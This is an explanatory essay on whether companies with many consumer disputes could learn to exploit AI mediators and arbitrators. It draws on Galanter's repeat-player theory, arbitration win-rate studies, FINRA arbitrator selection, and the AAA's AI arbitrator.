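# How companies with many consumer disputes could learn to exploit AI mediators

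## Repeat players, one-shotters and AI mediators

A consumer dispute is a disagreement between a company and someone who buys, rents or takes out insurance from it. Few of these disputes reach a judge. Many end at the company's complaints desk or when the customer gives up, and some go to a neutral, a third party who helps both sides settle or decides for them. Neutrals have nearly always been people, but language models can now do parts of the job. A company with thousands of similar disputes may encounter the same software in all of them. It could learn how the software responds and adjust its conduct, which a customer who uses the software only once could not do.

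Suppose a customer buys $180 headphones from an online marketplace, and one side doesn't work when they arrive. She asks for a refund, but the marketplace refuses because she broke the seal on the box. This is the only dispute she will ever have with the company. She first reads the terms of sale after the problem arises, doesn't know whether $90 would be a good offer, and has to decide whether pursuing the refund is worth an evening of filling in forms.

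The marketplace has 50,000 disputes like hers. It wrote the terms and knows what customers in her position usually accept. It can ignore the $180, but lowering the average payout by $3, which she would hardly notice, would save it $150,000.

The legal scholar Marc Galanter introduced the terms "one-shotter" and "repeat player" in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). He started his analysis from the people who use the legal system, rather than from its rules as most analyses do. A one-shotter goes to court only occasionally, like the spouse in a divorce or the person hurt in a car accident. A repeat player, such as an insurance company or a prosecutor, goes through many similar cases over time. Galanter then narrowed "repeat player" to an ideal type, a party that has had and expects repeated litigation, has little at stake in any single case, and has the resources to pursue its long-run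 interests. This definition excludes the destitute alcoholic, his example of someone who is repeatedly in court but gains almost nothing from the experience.

The one-shotter's claim, by contrast, is either too large for her (a serious injury, a criminal charge) or, like the claim over the headphones, too small to be worth the cost of enforcing. Galanter meant the two types as the ends of a continuum. He wrote mainly about litigation, but said in a footnote that a repeat player may make or resist claims in or out of court. He added that the most successful repeat players may be those whose opponents give up.

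### What the repeat player gains

Galanter listed nine advantages, several of which come from preparation. A party that has been through the process knows what will matter later, so it writes the form contract, asks for the security deposit and keeps the right records. In the headphones case, the marketplace has already decided what counts as "opened" and which photographs its returns page will accept. Expertise also costs less for a party that uses it every day. An insurance company employs adjusters, who negotiate injury claims all year and cost less than lawyers, but the injured person has no equivalent to hire.

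Familiarity with officials also helps repeat players, even without corruption. Galanter quoted an account of a court where creditors came to collect debts from people's wages. The clerk grouped each big creditor's cases together and gave different creditors different days, which evened out his workload and saved the creditors some trips. Over several months, the clerk and the creditors got to know each other. The observer saw no other favouritism, but the clerk was more willing to believe the creditor's version of events than the debtor's, because he knew the creditor but not the debtor.

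A repeat player also has a bargaining reputation to protect, which makes its threats and refusals more believable. And it can spread its risk over many cases. If every headphone case had an even chance of ending in a $180 award or nothing, taking all 50,000 to a final decision would cost the marketplace $4.5 million on average, with a standard deviation of only about $20,000 if the outcomes are independent. It can therefore treat each case as costing $90 and offer everyone $60. The customer has only one case, so she can't spread her risk. She might take the gamble when $180 is at stake, but if the dispute were about an insurer's refusal to pay for surgery, the certain offer would be much harder to turn down. Galanter expected one-shotters with a lot at stake to avoid risk in this way.

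Repeat players can also do what Galanter called playing for rules. They can lobby for better rules, and they can settle the cases likely to produce a bad ruling and fight the ones likely to produce a good one. One of his examples came from a study of car manufacturers and their dealers. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 on lawyers for a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide later cases, whereas the dealer mostly wanted his money. Galanter noted that this can work even if the forum doesn't admit that it makes rules, as long as the outcome of one case influences the next in a way the repeat player can predict. An AI mediator retrained on past settlements could meet that condition without issuing a precedent. The last two advantages Galanter listed are that repeat players are better at telling which rules will have an effect in practice, and that they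 can pay to make sure the favourable ones do.

Some factors favor the one-shotter. She has no future dealings to protect, so she can fight as hard as she likes without fear of reprisal, and a company may well believe a furious customer who says she'll spend a month on a $180 claim. Companies also fail to act like the single calculating player the theory assumes. Galanter reported that insurers sometimes took large cases to court when settling made more sense for the firm, because approving a settlement was a career risk for the employee responsible. He also did not equate repeat players with the rich. Governments sometimes litigate on behalf of the poor, and some criminal defendants have plenty of money.

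Galanter himself called his assertions speculative and tentative. *A Classic at 25* (1999), a commentary on his article and the research it inspired, argued that nobody had yet shown repeat playing to be important in litigation. The typology gives good reasons to look for an effect in practice, but it doesn't measure one. Researchers have since tried to do so using arbitration records.

### Mediation, arbitration and policies

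A mediator talks with both sides and tries to bring them to an agreement that either is free to refuse. An arbitrator considers both sides' cases and makes a decision, called an award, which is usually binding. An AI mediator is software that does the mediator's job, and an AI arbitrator is software that decides the case or drafts the decision.

The marketplace could learn which documents and arguments win with an arbitrator. It could also learn what makes a mediator step in, which offers the mediator treats as reasonable, and how hard the mediator will press a customer who hesitates. Most mediated settlements stay private, so researchers know more about arbitrators than about mediators, and findings about arbitrators may not apply to mediators. For example, a customer can reject a mediator's bad proposal but not an arbitrator's binding award.

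Online dispute resolution means handling disputes over the internet, through forms, messages or video. The term covers mediation and arbitration by an online neutral, as well as systems that have no neutral and only pass structured offers between the parties. Each party is left with a written record of what was submitted and what came back. A company with 50,000 such records can search them for patterns, which a customer with only one record can't do.

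A mediator's policy is the rule, written or learned, that turns what the mediator sees into messages and proposals. Let *h* be everything the mediator has seen so far in a dispute, including the claim, the evidence and the chat. The policy π(*m* | *h*) gives the probability that the mediator sends message *m* next, where *m* can also be silence. A policy is fixed if the same π applies in every dispute. Individual replies can still vary by chance, like throws of a loaded die, but the probabilities stay the same, and anyone who sees enough replies can estimate them.

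Human mediators also have policies in this sense, but their policies change with mood, fatigue and experience, and a company with many disputes will usually deal with many different mediators.

### An AI mediator at work

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) built a mediator whose policy is unusually easy to see. A small language model, GPT-5 mini, reads the conversation after every message from either side and rates from one to ten whether the mediator should step in. Its instructions are to let the parties resolve things themselves if possible, and to intervene if the conversation turns hostile or stalls, if the parties misunderstand each other, if one of them makes demands that the other can't meet, or if one of them asks for help. Any score above seven triggers a larger model, GPT-5, which writes the mediator's message under an instruction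 to stay neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. Hale and Gratch took the threshold from an earlier offline study, in which a cut-off of seven had produced more interventions in the disputes that ended in deadlock. The policy was fixed, although the same conversation could draw a different message on another run because they left the models' randomness at its default setting.

Hale and Gratch tested the AI mediator on a refund dispute. A buyer has ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believes the seller sent the wrong one, while the seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They can bargain over a full, partial or no refund, over both reviews, and over who apologises. Hale and Gratch recruited 164 people online to play the seller in one dispute each, and another language model, GPT-4o, always played the buyer. The AI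 mediated 55 of the disputes, human volunteers also recruited online mediated 50, and the other 59 had no mediator.

The sellers calmed down somewhat after the AI mediator stepped in. The average negative emotion in their messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from zero to one, a statistically significant drop. There was no significant drop after human mediators stepped in, or in unmediated disputes at the points where the small model would have done so.

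The emotion scores are only partly reliable, though. Another language model produced them by adding up anger, fear and sadness. When Hale and Gratch compared its scores with human ratings on a sample of 50 messages, only anger matched reasonably well (a correlation of .58, compared with .10 for sadness and .03 for fear). The safest reading is therefore that the sellers sounded less angry.

Hale and Gratch also asked whether the mediator helped the two sides find better deals. Before the dispute, each seller had divided 100 points among the issues according to how much they mattered, and the buyer's weights were the same every time. A party's score is its weight on each issue times how far it got its way there, from zero to one, summed over the issues:

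*U* = Σ *wᵢ* × *ℓᵢ*

The buyer put 57 points on getting a refund, 16 on getting the seller's review removed, 14 on keeping its own review up and 13 on an apology. The average seller put about 39 on avoiding a refund, 30 on getting the buyer's review removed, 16 on keeping its own review up and 15 on an apology. If the seller gives a full refund and both reviews come down, the buyer scores 73 and the average seller about 30, for a total of 103. If there is no refund and both reviews stay up, they score 14 and about 55, for a total of 69. The gap between such totals grows when the two sides care about different things.

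In disputes with more room for trades of this kind, the AI mediator tended to do better than the human ones. The difference was marginally significant for the joint score (p = .056), significant for the sellers' own points (p = .04) and not significant for the buyers' (p = .16). Someone walked out in 47 per cent of disputes with the AI mediator, 58 per cent with a human mediator and 54 per cent with no mediator, but differences of that size could easily be chance in a sample this small. The human mediators were novices, so these results don't show how the AI mediator would compare with a professional.

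For repeat players, how the AI mediator worked matters more than the headline results. It proposed a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the humans. For example, it would suggest that the buyer either return the jersey for a full refund and pay the postage, or keep it and get a partial refund. Hale and Gratch remark that such software may lean towards evaluative mediation, in which the mediator suggests solutions as well as keeping people talking. A mediator that proposes terms has more influence over who gets what, so it would be useful for a party to be able to predict those terms.

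The scores also leave out the merits of each case, such as whether the seller sent the wrong jersey. A mediator could raise the joint score in every dispute and still leave the party that was in the right with less than it was owed.

The experiment did not test whether a party could learn to exploit the mediator. Each human seller met the mediator at most once. The buyer resembled a repeat player, since the same model with the same preferences took part in every dispute, but Hale and Gratch did not set out to study whether the buyer could learn from one dispute how to do better in the next.

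### What is in use in 2026

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large not-for-profit that administers arbitrations and mediations, launched an AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The AAA trained the software on its own past construction awards, more than 1,500 of them according to the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026).

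A case begins when the parties upload their position statements, evidence and legal authorities. The software summarises these, and each party checks and corrects the summary. It then writes an account of the whole case with a timeline, which the parties can also comment on, but after that they see nothing until the end. The software sets out the key issues, and a human arbitrator edits them. It then analyses each issue, receives the arbitrator's feedback and drafts an award. The arbitrator revises the draft where necessary and issues the final version. The American Arbitration Association makes the human arbitrator responsible for catching the software's mistakes, according to its *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. The document gives no figure for how often arbitrators change the draft, which is needed to judge how far the software's policy decides the outcome.

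The American Arbitration Association now offers the service for commercial as well as construction cases, according to its *AI Arbitrator* page, but still only for two-party cases decided on documents alone. The July 2026 update, described in the association's *Release Notes*, restricts the service to claims for money and rules out binding arbitration in California. The association also offers a simulator, announced in March (American Arbitration Association, 2026), that lets a party try out its case alone.

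The product page doesn't list consumer cases, but the association expects to handle them eventually, and Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* names consumer and employment law among the areas the association has in mind. Some one-shotters may be using the system already. Since July the association has asked on its filing form for homeowner information about both the claimant and the respondent, which suggests that some construction cases are between a builder and a homeowner. For now both parties have to opt in. If the system is opened to consumer cases, the timing of the customer's consent will matter a lot, because a customer who agrees after the dispute has begun is in a very different position from one who agreed by accepting the company's terms of sale.

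In Canada, ADR Chambers (2026) launched an AI arbitrator in August for disputes over small sums, which are closer to the headphones example. The software makes the findings of fact and law and decides the case, and a human arbitrator checks that the reasoning is sound before the award is issued. The parties pay a fixed fee, and the company promises a result in under two months.

Both of these products arbitrate. The mediation tool that the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced in May only drafts the parties' agreement to mediate, and a person still does the mediating. Demand for mediation is growing, however. In the same announcement, the association reported that its commercial mediation filings grew by 15 per cent in 2025 and its consumer mediation filings by 79 per cent.

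## What arbitration records show about repeat players

Researchers have studied arbitration awards since the 1990s, and a California law now requires arbitration providers to publish basic facts about their consumer cases. Nearly every customer in these records appears only once, so researchers compare customers who faced a company with many cases to customers who faced a company with only one. Human arbitrators handled all of these cases, so anything the results suggest about AI mediators is an inference.

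### How much more often repeat players win

The first evidence came from disputes between employees and employers. *Employment Arbitration* (Amsler 1997, published under the name Lisa Bingham) examined 270 awards from 1993 and 1994, and counted an employer as a repeat player if it appeared in more than one. Employees who won against a repeat employer recovered 11 per cent of what they had claimed, compared with 48 per cent against a one-shot employer. Employees also won less often against repeat employers, in 16 per cent of cases rather than 71 per cent, according to *After the Revolution* (Horton and Chandrasekher 2015), which summarises the earlier research. Amsler's sample is small, though, and an employer with dozens of cases outside it could still count as a one-shot employer.

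Alexander Colvin's 2011 study used 1,213 employment awards from the American Arbitration Association. Horton and Chandrasekher report that employees in the study won 32 per cent of cases against one-shot employers and 17 per cent against repeat employers. After Colvin controlled for the year, whether the employee had a lawyer, and whether the arbitrator had dealt with the employer before, an employee's odds of winning were still about 49 per cent lower against a repeat employer.

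Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so a 49 per cent cut in the odds lowers the chance of winning by less than 49 per cent. An employee with a 32 per cent chance of winning has odds of 0.47. Cutting those odds by 49 per cent gives 0.24, or a chance of about 19 per cent.

For consumers, the results are less consistent. Researchers at the Searle Civil Justice Institute looked at 240 awards from 2007 and found almost no difference between repeat and one-shot companies. Horton and Chandrasekher collected 4,839 cases that consumers had filed with the American Arbitration Association between July 2009 and December 2013. An award was made in 1,407 of these cases, and consumers won 35 per cent of those. Horton and Chandrasekher counted any award of at least $1 as a win, so the headphones customer would have counted as a winner even if she had claimed $180 and received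 $5.

| Study | Awards | Claimant's win rate against one-shot companies | Claimant's win rate against repeat companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsler | 270, employment | 71% | 16% |
| Colvin | 1,213, employment | 32% | 17% |
| Searle Civil Justice Institute | 240, consumer | 55% | 52% |
| Horton and Chandrasekher | 1,329, consumer | 42% | 31% |

The last row leaves out some cases with several defendants. It also groups companies with two cases together with those with a thousand, so Horton and Chandrasekher sorted the companies by how often they appeared. Consumers did about as well against companies with two to 127 cases as against companies with only one, once the analysis allowed for the size of the claim, the type of hearing and the consumer's lawyer. Consumers' odds of winning were 79 per cent lower against companies with 128 to 276 cases, and 94 per cent lower against companies with more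 than 276.

These are falls in the odds of winning, although Horton and Chandrasekher describe them as falls in the probability. A consumer with a 42 per cent chance of winning against a one-shot company would have a chance of about 13 per cent against the middle group and 4 per cent against the busiest companies. The drop is still very large, but its exact size is uncertain. Wins against the busiest companies were so rare that Horton and Chandrasekher had only three when they tried to compare the amounts awarded.

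The type of dispute may also explain some of the drop. The records don't describe the claims in detail, and some claims are much harder to win than others. In a study of arbitration over financial products by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, consumers won 7 of 66 cases in which they disputed a debt, and 25 of 92 other cases. Horton and Chandrasekher removed the cases labelled as debt collection, but many disputes about loans and credit remained. Sallie Mae, a student lender, was one of the companies with more than 128 cases. If lenders make up much of the busiest group, consumers would win less often against that group even if experience gave companies no advantage.

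### Experience or size

A company with hundreds of cases has had hundreds of chances to learn what works. It is also usually large, with good lawyers, careful paperwork and the money to settle any claim it expects to lose. With those advantages, it might win just as often even if it had no previous experience of arbitration.

Settlement alone could produce a large gap. Suppose the headphones marketplace refunds every customer whose photographs show a factory fault, and contests only the claims where the customer seems to have dropped the box. It will win most of its awards even if the arbitrator is fair. In Horton and Chandrasekher's data, only 29 per cent of cases reached an award, while the parties settled 38 per cent and the consumer withdrew 30 per cent. Some of the withdrawals were probably private settlements. More than a thousand of the withdrawals came from one law firm, which filed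 and then dropped claims against AT&T Mobility.

The Searle researchers found some support for this explanation. They identified companies that had told the American Arbitration Association where to send new claims, a sign that they had dealt with it before. Consumers won 43 per cent of awards against these companies and 56 per cent against others. But the experienced companies had resolved 71 per cent of their cases before an award, compared with 55 per cent for the rest. The researchers concluded that experienced companies settle the strong claims and arbitrate the weak ones. In 2003, Elizabeth Hill had similarly proposed that employers with a good internal complaints process settle deserving employment claims there, so mostly weak ones reach an arbitrator.

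However, a company could learn from experience which claims to settle, because that choice depends on predicting what an arbitrator would do with them. In George Priest and Benjamin Klein's theory of litigation, which Horton and Chandrasekher use to interpret win rates, two sides that predict equally well and have equal stakes settle the clear cases and each win about half of the rest. If the company predicts better than the customer, it avoids fighting cases it would lose and wins more than half. A gap in win rates that comes from settlement could therefore still be a result of experience.

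The two explanations are hard to separate because of how researchers have counted experience. Horton and Chandrasekher scored each company by its total appearances over the whole period. Sallie Mae appeared 195 times, so it got the same score whether the customer filed in 2010 or 2013. This measures how many disputes a company has, but it can't show whether the company did better in later cases than in its first ones.

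Arbitrators might also favour companies that bring them work. Amsler found that employees won 5 of 20 cases in which the employer had used the same arbitrator before, and 86 of 155 in which it hadn't. Colvin found that the odds of an employee winning were 40 per cent lower when the arbitrator had handled one of the employer's cases before. Horton and Chandrasekher found almost the same drop for consumers, but it was no longer statistically significant once they sorted companies by their number of cases. A company with hundreds of cases will get some arbitrators again by chance, so repeat pairings may partly reflect how many cases it has. In their consumer cases, the advantage seems to come more from the company itself than from its relationship with any one arbitrator.

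In the 2015 results, consumers whose lawyers had appeared more than 179 times had much lower odds of winning than consumers with no lawyer, although the first group had only seven wins that could be used to compare award sizes. This is the opposite of what we would expect if experience of arbitration is valuable in itself, since it should then help consumers' lawyers too. Some of these lawyers were filing many similar claims against one company after the US Supreme Court allowed companies to block class actions, and such claims may have been weaker or less carefully prepared.

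The same two researchers later reached a different conclusion in *Arbitration Nation* (Chandrasekher and Horton, 2019), a much larger study of 40,775 cases filed with four arbitration providers between 2010 and 2016. Repeat-player companies still did well, but so did law firms that often represented the people suing them. In several of the settings studied, whether the claimant hired lawyers with arbitration experience affected win rates more than any other factor. The larger study deserves more weight, and it suggests that a one-shotter can hire some of the experience she lacks. But good law firms also turn away weak claims, so their success has the same two possible explanations as the companies'.

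Large companies may do just as well against consumers in court, but Horton and Chandrasekher point out that there is little data on consumer verdicts to compare with arbitration awards. Even with better data, the comparison would be difficult because different claims reach the two forums. So if some companies do better than others in arbitration, that doesn't show that arbitration is the cause. To find out whether knowledge of the neutral matters, researchers need a setting where a company can use that knowledge in a single step they can observe.

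### How brokerages choose their arbitrators

Choosing an arbitrator is such a step. In *Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2025) studied about 4,700 disputes between American investors and their financial advisers from 1998 to 2019. Almost every brokerage contract sends such disputes to arbitration at the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), so neither side can choose a different forum. The median investor asked for $240,000, so the stakes are much higher than for headphones.

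A computer draws a random list of possible arbitrators for each seat on the panel. For most of the period after 2007, the list had ten names and each side could strike four. Both sides then rank the remaining names, and the arbitrator with the best combined ranking gets the seat. Because the list is random, if some kinds of arbitrator are chosen from it more often than others, the parties' strikes and rankings are the likely reason.

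Egan and colleagues first had to show that the arbitrator affects the award. They compared each arbitrator's awards with those of others in the same place and period, adjusting for the allegations, the financial products, the size of the claim and the adviser's record. These facts explained 19 per cent of the variation in awards, and adding the arbitrators' identities raised this to 55 per cent. Some of the increase is noise, because adding thousands of variables improves the fit to any dataset. When Egan and colleagues randomly reassigned arbitrators to cases in the data, the figure still rose to 37 per cent.

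After correcting for noise, an arbitrator one standard deviation more industry-friendly than average awards an estimated 14 percentage points less of what the investor asked for, or $33,600 less on the median claim. "Industry-friendly" here means only that the arbitrator awards investors less than other arbitrators do in similar cases, and those lower awards could be closer to what the claims merit than a generous arbitrator's.

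In the 536 cases for which Egan and colleagues had the complete lists of arbitrators, those who gave below-average awards were about 50 per cent more likely to be chosen than those who gave above-average awards. If investors and brokerages were equally well informed, neither kind of arbitrator would have a better chance of being chosen, because investors would strike the least generous and brokerages the most generous.

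That figure comes from experienced arbitrators, who had made at least five awards and served as chairs. In the widest sample, the estimated effect was less than half as strong and only marginally significant, perhaps because it is hard to judge an arbitrator's leanings from a handful of awards. But the effect was in the same direction in every version of the analysis.

Until a rule change in 2007, each side could strike as many arbitrators' names as it liked. After FINRA limited the strikes to four, the brokerages' advantage in selecting arbitrators fell by more than half. The change gave brokerages fewer chances to use what they knew about arbitrators, but it didn't make them smaller or their lawyers worse, so size alone would not easily explain such a large drop.

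Investors could do the same research, because FINRA sends them a report listing each arbitrator's previous cases. They could look up the awards and work out which arbitrators tend to be generous, but few would do this for a single dispute. Brokerages, by contrast, reportedly keep private lists of arbitrators to strike, although Egan and colleagues have only anecdotal evidence of this.

Investors who hired lawyers specialising in this kind of arbitration had arbitrators who were more generous by about 8 percentage points of the amount claimed. Hiring a non-specialist lawyer made no clear difference. Investors who hired specialists may have differed from others in ways the data don't capture, but one would expect this result if knowledge of arbitrators is what matters.

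The evidence that brokerages improve with experience is much weaker. Egan and colleagues write in their introduction that a firm's advantage grows with experience, but later they call the evidence modest, and even that overstates it. Brokerages with more cases than the median got slightly less generous arbitrators, by 0.3 percentage points in the main estimate, but the difference was not statistically significant in any version of the analysis. Perhaps brokerages don't learn much from their own cases, or perhaps those with few cases hire lawyers who have learned from other companies' cases.

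### When arbitrators compete for work

A brokerage that strikes generous arbitrators changes who hears its own case. It may also make all arbitrators less generous, because FINRA pays them only for the cases they hear, and those who notice that generous colleagues get less work have a reason to award less. Comparing arbitrators can't detect this effect, because it would lower everyone's awards together, so Egan and colleagues built a mathematical model to estimate it.

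In the model, each arbitrator has a belief *b* about the fair award, as a share of what the investor asked for, and chooses an award *a* that may differ from it. The arbitrator's expected payoff is

*U* = Γ(*a*) × (*fee* − *θ* |*a* − *b*|)

Here Γ(*a*) is the chance of being chosen, *fee* is the payment for a case, and *θ* measures how much the arbitrator dislikes departing from the fair award. Brokerages know each arbitrator's *a*, but investors don't.

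Suppose the list has ten names and each side has four strikes. The brokerage strikes the four most generous arbitrators, and the investor, who can't tell them apart, strikes four at random. The six least generous arbitrators then have an equal chance of getting the case. If the investor knew as much as the brokerage, she would strike the four least generous, and one of the two in the middle would get the case.

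An arbitrator near the top of the list can therefore get more work by lowering *a*, but when everyone does so, the cut-off moves down too. If arbitrators cared only about money (*θ* = 0), they would end up giving the lowest possible award. But they also care about fairness, and Egan and colleagues used the 2007 rule change to estimate how much. Awards rose by about 5 percentage points when the number of strikes fell. The model reproduces that rise only if arbitrators will lower an award by one percentage point of the claim for about $100 of extra income.

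With these numbers, the model predicts that awards would average 61 per cent of the claim if the parties had no say in choosing the arbitrator, compared with 53 per cent under the existing system. On an average claim of about $750,000, the difference is $60,000. About 60 per cent of that difference comes from the brokerages' better use of strikes, and the rest from arbitrators competing for work.

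These figures depend on the model's assumption that every investor is uninformed, although the results for specialised lawyers suggest that some are not. The model also uses an arbitrator's private belief as the standard of fairness, and that belief could be wrong about the merits of a case.

The model also shows why helping a single customer may not be enough. An investor who hires a specialist can use her strikes well, but she still has to choose from arbitrators who have adjusted their awards to please brokerages. Some reforms that sound fair could also make things worse. Doubling arbitrators' pay would lower the average award by about 6 percentage points, because arbitrators would have more reason to compete for each case. If investors were as well informed as brokerages, higher pay would instead push awards towards the middle.

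### How the hearing changes the advantage

Experience can also help once the hearing has begun, and how much it helps depends partly on what the arbitrator does. *The devil is in the details* (Talesh and Alter, 2020) compares California and Vermont hearings under "lemon laws", which give a refund or replacement to people whose new cars have serious defects that the manufacturer can't fix. The two states have similar laws, but their hearings differ. Talesh and Alter observed 57 hearings, 16 in California and 41 in Vermont, some in person and the rest from recordings.

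In the California programmes, car manufacturers pay outside organisations to run the hearings. A single arbitrator, usually with no background in the car industry, decides each case. Arbitrators are trained to stay passive. One trainer said an arbitrator shouldn't ask how a defect affects the owner's use of the car, because that would be helping the owner prove her case.

In Vermont, the state runs the hearings, and a board of five decides the cases. Three are ordinary citizens, one is a technical expert and one is a car dealer. They question both sides as much as they like.

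Only one consumer in the 57 hearings had a lawyer. Most consumers told their story as it came to them and left out points that mattered legally. The manufacturers sent paid representatives who had been through many hearings and knew which facts counted. When the arbitrator stayed passive, the record reflected this difference in skill.

In one California hearing, the manufacturer's representative argued that a faulty relay had no effect on safety, and later admitted that he wasn't sure what the relay did. Neither the owner nor the arbitrator asked how he could know the fault didn't affect safety. In another hearing, the arbitrator asked whether the formula of a car's paint had changed, and the representative objected to the question. Talesh and Alter thought the representative was used to arbitrators who asked fewer questions.

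The Vermont board asked such questions all the time. When an owner had only described a problem, a member would ask how it affected the car's use, value and safety, which the law requires her to show. When a manufacturer's representative said he was confident that a new pump had fixed a car, the technical expert pointed out that the car had come back a day later. Members sometimes suggested causes for a defect that neither side had thought of.

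Talesh had found in earlier work that consumers won a refund or replacement twice as often in Vermont's state-run system as in California's private ones. The questioning at the hearings may explain some of the difference, but it's unclear how much, because the two systems also differ in who pays for them, who sits on the panel and how strictly they apply the rules of evidence. The cases may differ too, because Vermont consumers can choose a manufacturer-funded programme instead of the state board.

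Still, manufacturers sent experienced people in both states, and their experience seems to have helped them less where the panel asked questions. A mediator could also either ask questions or leave the parties to make their own case. Hale and Gratch told their AI mediator to let the parties resolve things themselves where possible, which is closer to the Californian approach. If that also leaves an inexperienced customer to find her own best arguments, a company could benefit from its experience without having learned anything about the mediator.

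### What the records leave open about learning

These studies establish that some companies with many cases win more often, and they give good evidence that brokerages gain from knowing more about arbitrators than their customers do. They don't show that companies improve with practice. To test that, a researcher would have to follow the same company from its first case to its two-hundredth, with similar disputes throughout, and see whether its results improved. Sorting companies by their total number of cases, or splitting them at the median, can't test this.

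In the brokerage study, firms learn which arbitrators are generous to consumers and avoid them. They may also adjust their evidence and arguments to the arbitrator they get, but Egan and colleagues didn't measure that. If the headphones marketplace had the same AI mediator in all 50,000 disputes, it couldn't choose between mediators. It could use what it learned about the mediator only by changing its own conduct, such as the size of its first offer or the wording of its refusal.

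## Which advantages remain when the neutral is software

Several advantages that repeat players have with human neutrals have no direct counterpart in software. An AI mediator earns no fee when a company chooses it again. It can't get to know the company's lawyers, as Galanter's court clerk got to know the big creditors, and it doesn't tire at the end of the day. In Egan, Matvos and Seru's model, about 40 per cent of what investors lost came from arbitrators competing for work, which software with no income has no incentive to do.

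Software could also help customers in ways that human neutrals rarely have time for. In the lemon-law hearings, the Vermont board asked car owners about points they had left out. An AI mediator could ask such questions in every $180 dispute at almost no extra cost, including disputes that customers now drop because a human mediator would cost more than the amount at stake.

Two executives of the American Arbitration Association (AAA) made a similar case for their AI arbitrator in the association's podcast *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*. Frank Rossi, the chief operating and revenue officer, said that people tune out when someone drones on, whereas software will process the whole argument. Bridget McCormack added that it never gets "hangry". They were promoting their own product, but the same points would apply to an AI mediator.

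Another hope is that software will apply one standard to everyone. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested this with 1,000 complaints by American consumers about financial companies. Two language models, told to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest writers of different ages, places, education and social class. Three AI systems then decided whether the writer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

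Styles typical of older, college-educated and higher-status people did slightly better, but the rate at which the systems awarded money never differed by more than half a percentage point between groups. Changing the relevant facts had at least 49 times as much effect as changing the style. So the systems came close to applying one standard to different groups of people.

They were less consistent on individual complaints. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 per cent of the time. Some rewrites had changed a fact that mattered, but disagreements persisted among those that passed a check for such changes. At the same rates, rewriting the customer's complaint in another style would change the decision in 1,300 to 3,150 of the marketplace's 50,000 disputes. If the changes are random, they favour neither side on average. A company would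 gain from them only if it could learn which wordings move decisions in its favour.

Priest's systems decided each case from a single text. A mediator exchanges many messages with both sides, so wording may matter more in mediation, but nobody has run the same test on an AI mediator.

### The provider's livelihood

The provider that runs the software still needs business, and the company usually writes the clause that names the provider. A marketplace that is unhappy with a provider can take its 50,000 disputes elsewhere. The headphones customer has only one dispute, and she probably never noticed the provider's name in the terms of sale.

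David Horton, one of the two researchers behind the consumer arbitration studies, expected companies and arbitration providers to adopt AI decision-makers together. In *Forced Robot Arbitration*, Horton (2024) started from the common objection that AI judges can't explain their decisions, which in a court might violate a party's right to due process. But arbitration is already private and often confidential, and many awards come without reasons or even a written text, so a provider would lose little by using software that can't explain itself.

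Horton also thought the technology was good enough for simple, recurring disputes, such as debt collection or claims that a company wrongly treated an employee as a contractor. He pointed to Blue J, a program built from 600 Canadian tax decisions, which uses the answers to 21 questions about a worker's job to predict how a court would classify the worker. Horton reports that it was right more than 90 per cent of the time on its training data, but programs usually do better on the cases used to train them than on new ones.

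His last reason was cost, especially in mass arbitration, where lawyers file thousands of individual claims against one company at once. The company owes a fee on every claim. Under an American Arbitration Association fee schedule from 2021, it paid $300 each for the first 500 cases, $225 for the next 1,000, $150 for the next 1,500 and $75 for each case after that. If all 50,000 headphones customers filed, the marketplace would owe about $4.1 million before anyone looked at a claim. That bill gives the company a reason to settle. Software that decides cases cheaply would shrink the bill, so consumers would lose some bargaining power even if the software were perfectly neutral.

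The American Arbitration Association began its AI arbitration with construction disputes in which both parties opt in, so adoption has not so far followed the route Horton described, through clauses that customers can't negotiate. The law may be one obstacle. Horton argued that the Federal Arbitration Act, which makes American courts enforce arbitration clauses, covers only decisions by a person, and that each state could therefore choose whether to allow AI arbitration. Evans (2026) also concluded in *The Silicon Arbiter* that, under the current act, courts can't enforce awards made without a human. The legal scholar Imre Szalai disagrees because he thinks the act lets the parties choose an AI arbitrator. An AI mediator would avoid much of this dispute because it makes no award.

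The National Arbitration Forum, a Minnesota company, is the best-known case of a provider accused of depending on one side. It handled 214,000 debt-collection cases in 2006, according to a press release from the state's attorney general that Horton cites. On 14 July 2009 the attorney general, Lori Swanson, sued the Forum, accusing it of presenting itself as neutral while hiding its ties to the debt-collection industry.

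Swanson alleged that the Forum had encouraged credit card companies to name it in their contracts, according to the ABA Journal's *Minn. AG Sues Credit Card Arbitration Company, Claims Hidden Industry Ties*. She also alleged that funds linked to a large debt-collection agency owned part of the Forum. American Banker's *National Arbitration Forum To Cease Hearing Card Disputes* puts the alleged investment at $42 million. Swanson's office quoted what it said was the Forum's sales pitch to card companies, which described a customer who "does not know what to expect from arbitration and is more willing to pay" (*St. Louis Park company agrees to stop handling consumer arbitration disputes*, Lori Swanson's website).

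The Forum denied the allegations but settled within a week. It agreed to stop handling consumer and employment arbitrations from 24 July but kept its other work, such as disputes over internet domain names (Ballard Spahr, *NAF Agrees To Exit Consumer Arbitration Business*, 2009). The American Arbitration Association then suspended its own consumer debt cases (Legal Newsline, *Swanson's arbitration suit still making waves*).

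Because the case settled so quickly, no court tested the allegations, and they don't establish how far the Forum's awards departed from the merits. They also involve an ownership link that most providers don't have. But the alleged sales pitch, contract clauses and investors would have been the same if software had decided every case.

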